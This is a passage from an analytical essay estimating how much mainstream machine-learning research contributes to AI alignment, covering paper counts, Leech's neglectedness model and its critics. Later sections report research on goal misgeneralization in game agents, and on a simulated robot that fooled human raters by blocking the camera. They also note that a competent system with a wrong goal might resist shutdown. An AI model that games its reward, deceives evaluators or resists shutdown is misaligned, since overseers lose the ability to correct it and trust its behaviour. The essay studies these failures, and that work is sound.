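Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. The safety terms included "power-seeking" and "shutdown problem", but also "AI robustness", "out-of-distribution", "explainability" and "formal verification". In a test on papers they had labelled by hand, the keyword search had a false-positive rate of 41% for safety, so they had a language model read the matching papers and decide whether each one's main contribution was to safety or ethics. They described safety to the model as the technical challenge of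 making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and likely to behave as intended. This left 6,442 papers.

Silva and Oduro found 4,317 of those papers in their own corpus. Roytburg and Miller had classed 1,882 of them as safety, with a further 344 on explainability. Here is where Silva and Oduro's first pass put the 1,882, with the shares converted into approximate numbers of papers:

| Silva and Oduro's class | Share | Papers |
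|---|---|---|
| Safety | 27.3% | 514 |
| Reliability and explainability | 31.0% | 583 |
| General machine learning | 32.1% | 604 |
| Ethics | 9.6% | 181 |

Only about a quarter of the papers count as safety work under the narrow definition. Switching to the broad definition multiplies the total by 3.7, which divides the last factor in the neglectedness formula by 3.7.

The two models' classifications differ mostly on safety. The models are probably not simply unreliable, since they mostly agreed about ethics. Of the 2,091 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as ethics, Silva and Oduro's first pass put 81% in the same category.

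The 583 papers under reliability, which cover subjects such as robustness, uncertainty and verification, matter most to the dispute over mainstream research. Silva and Oduro suggest that readers who prefer a broad definition add these papers to those under safety, which would give 1,097 papers, or 58% of the original 1,882.

The 604 papers under general machine learning are a separate problem because, according to Silva and Oduro, they use the vocabulary of safety in another sense. Their example is conservative reinforcement learning, which typically trains an agent on recorded data and discourages it from trying actions the data barely covers. If they are right, almost a third of the broad total is counted only because of shared words, and even people who want to count robustness research should leave these papers out. But they may not be right about all 604. Roytburg and Miller trace technical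 safety research to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 agenda whose five problems include getting agents to explore safely, and some work on cautious agents would fit there.

The figure of 514 is probably too high for the narrow definition, because it comes from the model's first pass, which included every uncertain case. On the second pass, Silva and Oduro confirmed 69% of all the possible safety papers. If the same proportion held for these 514, about 350 of the 1,882 papers would remain, or fewer than one in five.

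The narrow set is not contained in the broad one. Silva and Oduro's first pass found 3,172 possible safety papers, and only about 680 of them appear among the 4,317 matched papers under any of Roytburg and Miller's labels. Part of the gap exists because Roytburg and Miller didn't have the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, and about 1,100 of their papers from the shared conferences had no match. These omissions look too small to explain the rest. Roytburg and Miller's keyword search probably missed many papers that even a strict reader would call safety papers, so a count can be too low even when it includes too much mainstream research.

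### What a list of organisations misses

Counts by affiliation go wrong in the other direction. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers in the tracker had a link to a safety organisation or funder on its list. In 2026 only 150 of 954 did, which is 16%. (The tracker's compilers couldn't retrieve another 45 papers from that year.)

Counting safety papers in 2026 by affiliation would have found about 150 and missed about 800, giving a total roughly six times too low. The compilers think they missed a tenth of affiliations, but correcting for that raises the 150 to only about 167. Researcher headcounts that start from known organisations have the same weakness, which has become more serious over time because researchers outside these organisations have produced most of the growth.

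Funding is an especially unreliable way to identify the field, because whether a university group is counted depends largely on one donor's choices. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers across all years, while the next most common philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in ten.

This supports part of Leech's complaint that the usual totals are too low, but it doesn't show that the missing 800 papers are mainstream research. They count as safety under a definition centred on advanced AI and misalignment, and many of the researchers may well describe their work as AI safety. A professor who studies how to supervise language models and has no link to a tracked organisation is still doing labelled research under the ordinary test, which is how the work is described in the paper. The figure is almost no help in deciding whether to count people like Liu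 and colleagues, whose paper would not be among the 954.

### Who writes with whom

If mainstream and alignment researchers often wrote papers together, that would be some evidence that they work on related problems. The best-known figure on collaboration, however, is for safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller built a network of 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in their collection and linked those who had written together. They report that 83.1% of the links connected people in the same group.

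The safety group includes robustness and verification, so a specialist in image classifiers and someone who studies deceptive AI could both belong to it. A reader couldn't tell from the 83.1% whether those two had ever written a paper together. The figure is more informative about fairness research than about the other mainstream fields, because most fairness research falls in the ethics group. It suggests that fairness researchers and safety researchers seldom collaborate.

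Even that separation is smaller by another of their measures. Within five steps through shared co-authors, 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected, compared with 21.5% if the labels had been random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors were connected within five steps, so ethics researchers were, if anything, slightly further from one another than from safety researchers. More than half of the 4,564 authors had used terms from both lists.

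Co-authorship is an imperfect measure of influence, because a researcher can use someone's attack software for years without meeting them. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their network leaves out this kind of exchange.

### Usefulness

None of these counts measures how much the papers help with alignment. A paper that raises accuracy under attack by 0.4 points counts the same as one that supplies a method every alignment team goes on to use. Even people who agreed completely on scope would still not know what relevance discount to apply.

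The tracker's compilers considered scoring each paper's relevance to existential risk, but decided against it because they found that language models judged this poorly and that even people's judgements could be contradictory. Their model scores how central safety is to each paper, but a paper can be entirely about safety without helping anyone.

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of close to 4,000 papers. Its creator started with about 350 safety papers, gathered about 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's Claude pick out and summarise those that were clearly about AI safety. The creator thought most of the papers in the database were not substantive, and blamed academic incentives, which reward new papers that other academics cite. This is a self-described newcomer's impression, not a measurement. But it applies to papers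 that everyone would call safety research, so a lack of substance isn't confined to mainstream work. If most papers labelled as safety research contribute little, a mainstream paper needs to contribute only a little to match the average one.

Citation counts don't settle the question either. ETO found that safety articles had an average of 28 citations, against 16 for AI articles in general, but under ETO's definition many of those 28 may come from other robustness or fairness papers. The Claude project collected papers that cite known safety research, so it would miss a mainstream method that alignment researchers rely on unless the paper introducing the method cited that research.

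As Riedel pointed out about the earlier database, the important measure is how often safety papers cite the work. The tracker's compilers suggest checking next whether papers from safety organisations cite papers by outsiders. Frequent citations would make it more plausible that the outside work is useful. But researchers also cite papers to give credit, provide background or report that a method failed, so someone would still have to test the methods on alignment problems.

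## Estimating what unlabelled research adds

How much mainstream research contributes to alignment depends on how much of it is relevant and how much the relevant part is worth compared with labelled research. Gavin Leech tried to estimate both in July 2020, in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, and several readers disputed his numbers in the comments.

### Leech's model

Leech was responding to very low estimates of the field's size. In 2017, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on making AI safe. Seb Farquhar's total for 2018 was $9.09 million, which, according to a footnote, left out anyone who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for other reasons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom said in 2016 that any one of the large company buildings along a city highway had more resources than all of AI safety. Estimates like these had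 helped persuade Leech that AI safety was the best thing to work on, but Leech later decided they were too low because they left out people like those in Farquhar's footnote.

Even the labelled researchers were hard to count. Since late 2018, 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and Leech knew that 37 of them were full-time. A review of the field's output in 2019 covered about 110 researchers. The AI Watch database listed 778 people, but many were inactive or worked on other risks. Perhaps a third of labelled research took place at universities, and Leech counted it only as labelled research to avoid counting it twice.

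For the mainstream side, Leech started from a rough estimate that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. Most of them do nothing relevant to alignment, so Leech filtered them using four quantities:

- **C** is the share of AI research that is about capabilities, which means making systems able to do more.
- **S** is the share that is about short-term safety, or making existing systems safe.
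- **CS** is the share of capabilities research that overlaps with short-term safety.
- **SL** is the share of short-term safety research that overlaps with long-term safety, which here means controlling AI that is at least as generally capable as people.

The relevant share of academic AI research, SR, is then

$$\text{SR}=(\text{C}\times\text{CS}\times\text{SL})+(\text{S}\times\text{SL})$$

The first term covers capabilities research that also makes current systems safer. Leech took an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who imagined a company training a robot to clean houses. If the company rewards the robot only for removing dust, it may throw out valuable objects that happen to be dusty, or rip open a cushion to get at the dust inside. Nobody would buy that robot, so a company that just wants a capable product has to work out how to give it better goals. The second term covers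 people who work on short-term safety directly. (S has to leave out any capabilities research already in the first term, or the formula counts it twice.)

Multiplying SR by the number of academics estimates the number of relevant researchers. Leech then applied a relevance discount of 80%, counting five of them as one labelled researcher. Some reasons for the discount apply to academia in general, such as the pressure to publish quickly and conform. Others are specific to alignment, which had no agreed approach for ordinary science to build on. Leech ignored the advantages of academic work, including experienced supervisors, influence over policy and students, and access to government money. Leech also left out industry, which published about a tenth as many AI papers as academia.

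Because of these choices, Leech presented it as a conservative estimate that academics in adjacent areas contribute at least as much as labelled researchers, to within an order of magnitude. Leech was confident that the contribution was notable but not about any particular figure, and called the confidence interval vast. The Centre for Effective Altruism gave the post a small prize. According to CEA (2020), the judge who wrote about the post admired how it set out both sides but didn't know what to make of its conclusions.

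The estimate is only conservative if 80% really is a harsh discount, and most of the argument was about that.

### A worked example

Some numbers, chosen purely for illustration, show how the formula behaves. Suppose that there are 90,000 academics, that 80% of AI research is about capabilities (C = 0.8) and 2% about short-term safety (S = 0.02), that a tenth of capabilities research overlaps with short-term safety (CS = 0.1), and that a fifth of short-term safety research overlaps with long-term safety (SL = 0.2). Then

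$$\text{SR}=(0.8\times0.1\times0.2)+(0.02\times0.2)=0.016+0.004=0.02$$

and 2% of 90,000 is 1,800 relevant researchers. After an 80% discount they are worth 360 labelled researchers. After a 98% discount they are worth 36. If there are 100 labelled researchers, mainstream research contributes more than three times as much as they do in the first case and about a third as much in the second. The two sides are equal at a discount of about 94%.

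SL appears in both terms, so the formula simplifies. With $N$ academics and a discount of $d$, the contribution in labelled-researcher equivalents is

$$N\times(\text{C}\times\text{CS}+\text{S})\times\text{SL}\times(1-d)$$

In the example, everything before SL comes to 9,000 people whose work bears on the safety of current systems. The rest depends on two numbers that nobody has measured:

| SL | 80% discount | 90% discount | 98% discount |
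|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 90 | 45 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 360 | 180 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 900 | 450 | 90 |

By comparison, the uncertainty about the number of academics hardly affects the estimate. Leech's low figure of 84,000 gives 336 instead of 360, and the high figure of 103,000 gives 412.

SL and the discount also overlap in meaning. Someone who thinks most robustness research is irrelevant can express this with a low SL or a high discount, but doing both counts the same doubt twice. An SL of 0.02 with a discount of 98% leaves fewer than four of the original 90,000 researchers, which is probably fewer than anyone choosing the two numbers separately would intend. Leech accepted that SL could be close to zero if short-term and long-term safety are different kinds of problem. In that case the size of academia would not matter.

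Of the 1,800 relevant researchers in the example, 1,440 work on capabilities and only 360 on short-term safety as such. One commenter objected that most mainstream research either advances capabilities more than safety or is neutral between them, whereas almost all labelled research favours safety. Excluding capabilities researchers for this reason cuts the total by four-fifths, leaving 72 after Leech's discount.

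### How large should the discount be?

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, gave about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right about the relative contributions, but thought it more likely that the discount should be larger. His main reason was that alignment probably requires focused attention, so people with other aims won't help much with its core problems. He suggested starting from the value of what labelled and unlabelled research had each produced, and credited labelled research with about 70% of the total.

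If 100 labelled researchers produce 70% of the value, the remaining 30% is worth about 43 labelled researchers. Dividing 43 by the 1,800 relevant researchers in the example gives each a weight of 0.024, a discount of nearly 98%.

Leech's discount leaves more than eight times as much unlabelled research as Shlegeris's, but Shlegeris still allowed that nearly a third of the valuable work came from outside the labelled field. In the neglectedness formula, going from 100 researchers to 143, as Shlegeris's discount implies, reduces the value of an additional researcher by 30%. Going from 100 to 460, as Leech's implies, reduces it by 78%. The smaller correction would change few people's careers, while the larger could reasonably change some.

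Shlegeris also noticed that Leech had listed nine relevant academic contributions from about two decades, but then named two pieces of labelled work from 2019 alone that seemed more significant than any of them. Leech replied that the nine were just the ones that had come to mind, and that someone who knew more about AI would presumably find many more. That is fair, but it means the list can't support any particular discount. Leech agreed that weighting by value was clearly better than counting researchers, and had used headcounts because they were easier to get.

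Part of the disagreement was about how well general skill in AI research transfers to alignment. Leech had assumed that it transfers fairly well. *The role of academia in AI safety* relies on a similar assumption when it argues that the problem needs machine-learning experts and won't get solved without academia. Shlegeris was more doubtful, at least about supervisors. His impression was that most people doing safety research at universities had advisers who didn't have very smart thoughts about long-term alignment. Both views could be right if experts are very useful once someone else has chosen the problem.

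A commenter called Vojta asked how much less useful research becomes when the researcher doesn't know that AI might threaten humanity. He guessed that the loss might be only 10%, but said he wouldn't be too surprised by 98%. He pointed out that if the loss is large, persuading academics to work on a problem for the right reasons could multiply the value of their work, so it wouldn't be a reason to ignore academia. With the example's numbers, eliminating a 98% loss for 100 of the 1,800 relevant researchers would add the equivalent of 98 labelled researchers, more than twice what all 1,800 contributed before.

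### Doesn't every problem have neighbours?

Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, accepted Leech's central point but said that it applies to most problems. Another commenter compared AI safety to animal welfare. A huge number of academics study animals, and some of their work is relevant to which animals are sentient or how farmed animals fare, but the commenter thought it would be odd to conclude that animal welfare isn't neglected.

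If every problem received the same proportional help from neighbouring fields, correcting for that help would leave the problems' ranking unchanged. Todd thought the correction should be larger for causes that look very small, so it would probably make AI safety look less neglected relative to climate change, though perhaps not relative to other tiny fields. Leech agreed about rankings but thought the absolute amount of help still mattered, for example to someone planning a career in AI safety, who would want to know whether thousands of capable people are about to enter the field.

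Todd also pointed to guidance from 80,000 Hours on this problem. It distinguishes direct effort, by people consciously working on a problem, from indirect effort by everyone else. Most progress against ageing, for example, has probably come from biomedical researchers who weren't trying to prevent it. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort under neglectedness and adjusts for indirect effort under solvability. If most of the work is indirect, a large percentage increase in direct effort will achieve less than the percentage suggests.

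The two methods give the same answer when they are done properly. Let $L$ be the number of labelled researchers and $M$ the contribution of mainstream research in the same units, and suppose that the two kinds of effort can replace each other. One new labelled researcher increases direct effort by $1/L$, but direct effort is only $L/(L+M)$ of all effort. So

$$\frac{1}{L}\times\frac{L}{L+M}=\frac{1}{L+M}$$

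With 100 labelled researchers and a mainstream contribution equivalent to 360 more, a newcomer adds 1% to direct effort and 0.22% to total effort. A reader who adds the 360 to the headcount and also lowers the solvability score because outsiders do most of the work makes the same correction twice. If 80,000 Hours had already lowered the solvability score for AI safety by the right amount, Leech's estimate wouldn't be a reason to change the overall ranking. But solvability scores are rough judgements, so it is hard to tell whether they already include this correction.

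The equation fails if the two kinds of effort can't replace each other. One commenter thought robustness and alignment were both necessary. If so, adding thousands of robustness researchers to the total would make the problem look well staffed even if almost nobody were working on hidden goals. Leech replied that the post wasn't meant to imply that direct work was unnecessary.

### Building a field and solving its problem

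Applying a single discount also obscures a difference between past and future research. One commenter proposed separating work that improves machine learning in general, such as better theory, tools and working practices, from work on the alignment problem itself. A well-developed field makes every nearby problem easier, so some of the credit for solving alignment should go to the people who built it. But as a field grows, general research spreads over more topics, so each additional year of it does less for alignment unless alignment becomes one of the field's main interests.

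If that is right, the discount should be fairly low when estimating how much past machine-learning research has contributed to alignment, and higher when estimating what next year's research will add. Neglectedness is mostly about future research, so the commenter expected returns from general academic research to fall much faster than returns from labelled research.

Another reader thought the discount would depend on the kind of question. People with academic freedom may well find answers to fundamental mathematical or philosophical questions by chance, because they happen to have the right background knowledge. Making a particular advanced system safe is more like engineering, and the Wright brothers couldn't have said much about the safety of a modern jet.

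Leech summarised the whole discussion as "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". That seems about right for the claim that labelled headcounts leave something out. It is less convincing for the claim that the missing part is as large as the labelled part, because that claim depends on the numbers. Leech asked whether anyone could replace the headcount with a measure of progress on the actual problem, and said that any such measure would make the model much more useful.

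### Different discounts for different fields

Leech applied the same discount to every field, although the fields clearly aren't equally relevant. One commenter thought formal verification was not yet useful for safety, because researchers can only prove that a system meets a specification, and nobody knows how to write one for "doesn't manipulate us". A commenter named Dan, who was putting medical AI into hospital radiology clinics, estimated that more than 90% of explainability research had very little value for understanding how models work.

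Andrew Critch went through ten research areas in 2020 and scored each for its helpfulness to "existential safety", which means preventing AI from posing risks comparable to human extinction. The scores suit this question in one respect. They don't assume that people who care about extinction will be the ones using the research, so they reflect what an ordinary contribution to a field is likely to do. Critch also scored each area's neglect, in the sense of how little technical progress it had made compared with what was needed. Five of the ten were:

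| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1/10 | 5/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| Preference learning | 1/10 | 5/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Agent foundations | 3/10 | 9/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 |
| Fairness | 6/10 | 7/10 | 3/10 | 2/10 |
| Interpretability | 8/10 | 8/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |

Out-of-distribution robustness is about how well systems work in conditions unlike those in training. Critch thought that companies would mostly use progress on it to release AI products sooner, and that its researchers rarely reflect on how those products affect society. Critch therefore rated the research 1/10 for helpfulness. Its separate neglect score is low because companies have strong commercial reasons to pay for robustness, since they can't sell systems that break in new conditions.

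A reader questioned the claim about faster releases, arguing that if a company releases a product once its reliability and speed together reach some threshold, research that improves reliability lets the company release a more reliable but somewhat slower product, which is safer for the public. Critch replied that reliability dominates these decisions so strongly that it might as well be the only factor. In his view, companies wait until a product is reliable enough, so better robustness research leads them to release it earlier, when it is about as reliable as it would have been otherwise. One could test the two positions by checking whether products launched after a jump in robustness were more reliable than earlier ones or just came out sooner.

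Fairness scored much higher, mostly for its expected social effects rather than its methods. Researchers who try to make a system fair must express a social value in terms a computer can use, and Critch hoped that doing so would make them think more about society. Concern for fairness might also discourage letting a few people take risks on everyone's behalf. Critch's most important reason was that fairness research shows that public demands on AI can be met. If a government wants lenders to treat groups equally and the lenders answer that no algorithm can do it, a published method makes that claim harder to believe. This helps establish that governments can regulate AI.

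Interpretability scored highest of the five. Critch expected it to help developers avoid misjudging their own systems and help outsiders hold developers to account. It might also help rival countries agree on treaties, if each could see enough of what the other's systems were doing.

These scores could be read as discounts, with 1/10 meaning a 90% discount and 8/10 a 20% discount. If the 1,800 researchers in the example were split equally between robustness, fairness and interpretability, they would count as 60, 360 and 480 labelled researchers respectively. The total of 900 is two and a half times the figure from Leech's flat 80% discount. If 1,400 of them worked on robustness and 200 on each of the other fields, the total would be only 420. On this reading, a total dominated by robustness papers should be discounted more than one dominated by interpretability papers.

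But this reading values labelled research at 10/10, and Critch scored it lower. He gave 3/10 to agent foundations, the mathematical study of how ideal agents would reason and decide, which was one of the most distinctive kinds of labelled research at the time. Compared with agent foundations, robustness research is worth about 67% less, fairness research twice as much, and interpretability research nearly three times as much.

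The scores don't measure relevance to alignment either. Preference learning, in which a system learns what a person wants, is very close to alignment as usually defined, but Critch gave it the same 1/10 as robustness. Critch thought that getting one system to serve one user does little to prevent disasters involving many people and many systems. Someone scoring the same areas for alignment would probably put preference learning well above 1/10 and fairness well below 6/10, since most of Critch's reasons for valuing fairness concern governance. Interpretability would probably stay high, because understanding a system is useful for both purposes.

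Even there, Critch's and Dan's estimates differ widely. Critch's score of 8/10 would make 600 explainability researchers worth 480 labelled ones, while discounting 90% of their work, as Dan does, would leave at most 60. Critch and Dan were partly judging different things, since an explanation may help a regulator without showing how a model works internally. But anyone who needs one number for the field would have to choose between estimates that differ at least eightfold.

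### How far to trust these judgements

Almost all of these discounts are opinions about the value of research, and *TASTE* (2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, provides some evidence on how reliable such opinions are. The study, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog in August, tested whether AI models could pick the proposal that experts had labelled as better in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model matched the experts' label 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers estimated that humans would match it 77% of the time.

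So people share some sense of what makes a good safety proposal, but would still disagree with the label on nearly a quarter of the pairs. Comparing a whole mainstream field with labelled research may be easier, if the differences are larger, or harder, because few people know both well. The labels on the pairs were also expert judgements, so matching them shows that people agree about research, not that they know which research will work.

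More importantly, choosing the better of two proposals is easier than setting a discount. Leech and Shlegeris would both usually prefer an hour of labelled research to an hour of mainstream research, but they disagreed about whether it was worth five times as much or closer to forty. Someone could rank every pair correctly without knowing which ratio was right, so even a perfect score on a test like this wouldn't settle the question.

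Averaging many people's estimates would remove only the part of the error that differs from person to person. The commenters under Leech's post mostly came from one community and had probably read many of the same arguments. If that community undervalues academic work, or overvalues its own, surveying more of its members won't reveal that bias.

### More labelled researchers than in 2020

The labelled field has grown a great deal since Leech wrote. The field growth analysis from 2025 estimated that technical AI safety had about 600 full-time equivalents, and 80,000 Hours has since put alignment and control together at around 1,000 people. Leech's model covers only technical academics, so the 600 is the fairer comparison. The 360 in the example would have more than quadrupled a labelled field of 100 people, but it would add only 60% to a field of 600. Mainstream research now matches labelled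 research at a discount of about 67%, compared with 94% before, so it falls behind at Leech's supposedly harsh 80%.

This unrealistically keeps the mainstream side at its 2020 size. But the number of AI academics would also have to have grown sixfold to restore the old balance. It probably hasn't, since safety's share of accepted papers in the conference tracker rose about twelvefold between 2020 and 2026. SL may have risen too. Companies now sell AI agents that act on their users' behalf, so research on making current products safe is probably closer to alignment than it was when most products were classifiers. A higher SL would push the estimate back up, by an amount nobody has measured.

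The figure of 600 is probably too low because it starts from known organisations, and counting the tracker's 2026 safety papers by affiliation would find only about a sixth of them. If researchers are missed at the same rate as papers, there could be around 3,600 labelled researchers, and the example's 360 would add just 10%. However, some of the 3,000 extra people may already be among the academics in Leech's model, and counting them as labelled would mean subtracting them from the mainstream total.

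Leech's decision to leave out industry also looks worse now. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, AI companies increasingly do their own work on making models safe and secure, work that might once have happened in universities. One commenter under Leech's post thought industry might take up safety research even if academia never did. Dan argued that every major company deploying machine learning was already struggling with robustness, and Leech agreed that industry would become the more important player. Much of what companies learn from this work never appears in a paper, so both Leech's formula and a count of publications would miss it.

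Leech's forecast has held up better than the estimate. Leech predicted that academia would do more and more safety research, and might eventually dwarf the small community that started it. The tracker's 2026 papers fit that prediction, since most had no tracked link to that community. But outsiders taking up alignment problems directly is not evidence that research on other problems was contributing all along.

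## The argument that the failures are of different kinds

Leech's estimate depends on short-term and long-term safety being similar problems. Some alignment researchers think they aren't, and their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Mainstream research reduces a system's errors relative to an objective that someone has already chosen.
2. In the central alignment failures, a system competently pursues the wrong objective.
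3. So progress in mainstream research need not make those failures any rarer.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) come close to stating the argument in this form in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They imagine a system that plans using two learned parts. A transition model predicts what each action will lead to, and a reward model scores the predicted outcomes. A better transition model normally means fewer blunders. But if the reward model is biased, a better transition model also makes the system better at bringing about outcomes that nobody wants.

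Suppose, for example, that the system carries out its plans successfully with probability $q$, and a failed plan is worth nothing. Raising $q$ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the expected value from 5 to 9 if the reward model picks plans worth 10, but the same improvement lowers it from −5 to −9 if the reward model picks plans worth −10. Ngo and colleagues conclude that methods that usually improve generalization may be "ineffective or harmful" when the goal is wrong.

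The argument's conclusion is fairly weak, since it only says that progress *need not* help. Someone who wants a relevance discount close to 100% needs the stronger claim that it doesn't help, and that depends on the field:

| Field | Usual target | What researchers take as given | Paired alignment problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Low loss under the worst allowed change to the input | The loss, the labels and the allowed changes | Goal misgeneralization |
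| Uncertainty | Confidence that matches accuracy | The correct labels | Being unsure about what people want |
| Explainability | A score for how much each part of an input influenced an output | The input and output | Finding hidden goals |
| Fairness | Equality between groups on a chosen statistic | The statistic and the groups | Deciding whose values count |
| Formal verification | Proof that a system meets a specification | The specification | Writing the right specification |

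The argument is strongest for verification and fairness. It is a good deal weaker for robustness, which Critch rated so low for other reasons.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known example of a system competently pursuing the wrong goal comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent learned through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. Its only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the level.

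The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout, but during training, going for the coin and going right had earned the same rewards, and the agent had learned to go right.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up experiment, a simple baseline agent got the coin 55.5% of the time. A standard agent, trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, did only 3.6 points better, and that advantage may just have come from avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who saw only a success rate of about 59% might think the agent was pursuing the coin clumsily, when it probably wasn't pursuing the coin at all.

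Langosco and colleagues also looked at what the agent had learned. Its actor chose the moves, and its critic estimated how much reward was coming. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through all 114 times it got there. The actor and critic had therefore learned different wrong goals.

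To define this kind of failure formally, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of a path $\tau$ through the game. One treats the system as an agent pursuing some reward function $R$, and the other treats it as a device following some fixed rule $d$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is how plausible each goal or rule seems beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent explanation fits better on average than the device explanation but the reward is low. The researchers tested this in a small grid world, using negative log-probabilities as scores, so lower scores mean a better fit. A system that went to the goal's old location scored 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device. One that got lost scored 72 as an agent and 69 as a device, so the device explanation fitted it slightly better.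 The definition separates a wrong goal from incompetence in a world this small, but the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger ones.

### Robust skills and robust goals

Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, had already suggested that robustness has two dimensions, one for whether a system's skills carry over to new situations and one for whether its goal does. Researchers usually measure robustness with a single number, such as how far performance falls in new conditions, and assume that more robustness is better. Mikulik argued that robust skills are only good insofar as the goal is robust too. People might prefer that some systems become totally confused in a new situation rather than competently pursue the wrong goal, because a competent system might resist being shut down.

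*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that does better when it is confused than when it skilfully pursues the wrong goal. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and during training a partner that knew the order showed it the way. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which typically does little harm because an agent that does nothing useful usually scores 0 or 1. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed skilfully and collected more and more negative reward, even though it could observe those rewards. Training the agent on upside-down pictures, an ordinary robustness technique, would presumably fix the harmless failure but not the harmful one.

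However, commenters on Mikulik's note disagreed about whether anyone can tell the two dimensions apart. One commenter offered a misclassified picture as a pure failure of skill, because a classifier isn't pursuing anything. Another asked why it wasn't a failure of the goal "classify pandas accurately". A robot that plans by searching through possible movements is an easier case, since it can fail in a new place just because the search is too hard. But someone who works backwards from the robot's behaviour, assuming that it plans perfectly, will still infer a goal that it never had.

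Shah and colleagues provisionally propose that a system is capable of a task if people can quickly tune it to do that task well, compared with training it from scratch. By this test, if a little extra training is enough to make the CoinRun agent fetch coins from anywhere, then it already had the skill and lacked only the goal. The test works reasonably well for game-playing agents. It is much less clear what it would mean for an image classifier, and Langosco and colleagues agree that the distinction between skill and goal is hard to draw outside reinforcement learning. Critics therefore can't simply object that Liu and colleagues improved the wrong dimension with their adversarially trained classifier.

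### Is moving the coin a robustness problem?

Liu and colleagues' work is based on the usual formal target for adversarial robustness, in which a developer trains a model against the most damaging change an attacker may make. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) stated this target for any set $S$ of allowed changes. In most adversarial robustness research, $S$ contains only tiny changes to each pixel. Moving the coin in CoinRun changes some pixels completely, so even a perfect solution for that $S$ would not guarantee anything about how a model behaves when the coin is moved.

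But the formula doesn't require the changes to be small. If $S$ included every level with the coin moved, and the loss penalized the agent for missing it, the agent would have to learn to fetch the coin to minimize the worst-case loss. Langosco and colleagues did something similar without an attacker. They trained agents on sets of levels in which the coin was sometimes in a random place, and found that moving it in just 2% of levels greatly improved the goal the agent learned.

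The experiment exposes a problem with the argument. The agent that runs past the coin does badly according to the reward it was trained on, so it makes an error relative to the given objective, which is the kind of error mainstream research is supposed to reduce. Shah and colleagues classify goal misgeneralization as a subset of generalization failures for much the same reason. An early abstract by Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, stressed that these failures bring different risks from the robustness problems usually studied. The full paper kept that point but called existing work on unfamiliar conditions "largely complementary". It suggested, for example, that training a model to rely on cues that hold across many environments might help it learn the true source of its reward.

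A harder problem is that somebody has to think of moving the coin. Sometimes the situation changes because the agent has become good at its task. In another game, Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for collecting apples and penalized it for being caught by monsters. It could also collect shields, each of which destroyed a monster on contact. Training games lasted only 25 steps and monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields was sensible. In 200-step games, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed when it could have been collecting apples. Training on 100-step games fixed the problem. But the developers of a more capable system may not be able to foresee every situation that its success could create, let alone train the system on them all.

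There may be ways around this. *CoinRun* also describes an agent that kept learning in the test levels without any information about their rewards. In one situation where the standard agent stayed stuck, this agent went back for the coin.

The argument also assumes that the objective stays fixed while researchers reduce errors, but developers of language models often learn part of the objective from data. They collect people's ratings of answers, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. Ngo and colleagues note that language models trained this way frequently produce text that the reward model scores highly but people rate badly. Such text resembles an adversarial example. A reward model that was harder to fool would be a better objective, so robustness research could improve the objective as well as the language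 model's skill at meeting it.

The CoinRun critic is a small example of a learned objective that failed when conditions changed. Fixing the critic might not have fixed the agent, though, because the actor didn't stop where the critic's estimate was highest. Still, the difference between robustness and goal misgeneralization seems to be one of degree. The gap is very wide for research on tiny pixel changes but fairly narrow for research on how agents behave in unfamiliar environments, where Hendrycks and colleagues wanted robustness researchers to study competent errors.

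### Confidence in the wrong label

A more robust reward model doesn't help if the human ratings are mistaken. Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated robot that people were training to grab a ball with a claw. It learned instead to put the claw between the camera and the ball, and people rewarded it because it looked as if it was holding the ball.

The example also shows what is missing from the usual target in uncertainty research. According to the definition that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) used in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence $p$,

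$$P(\hat{Y}=Y\mid\hat{P}=p)=p$$

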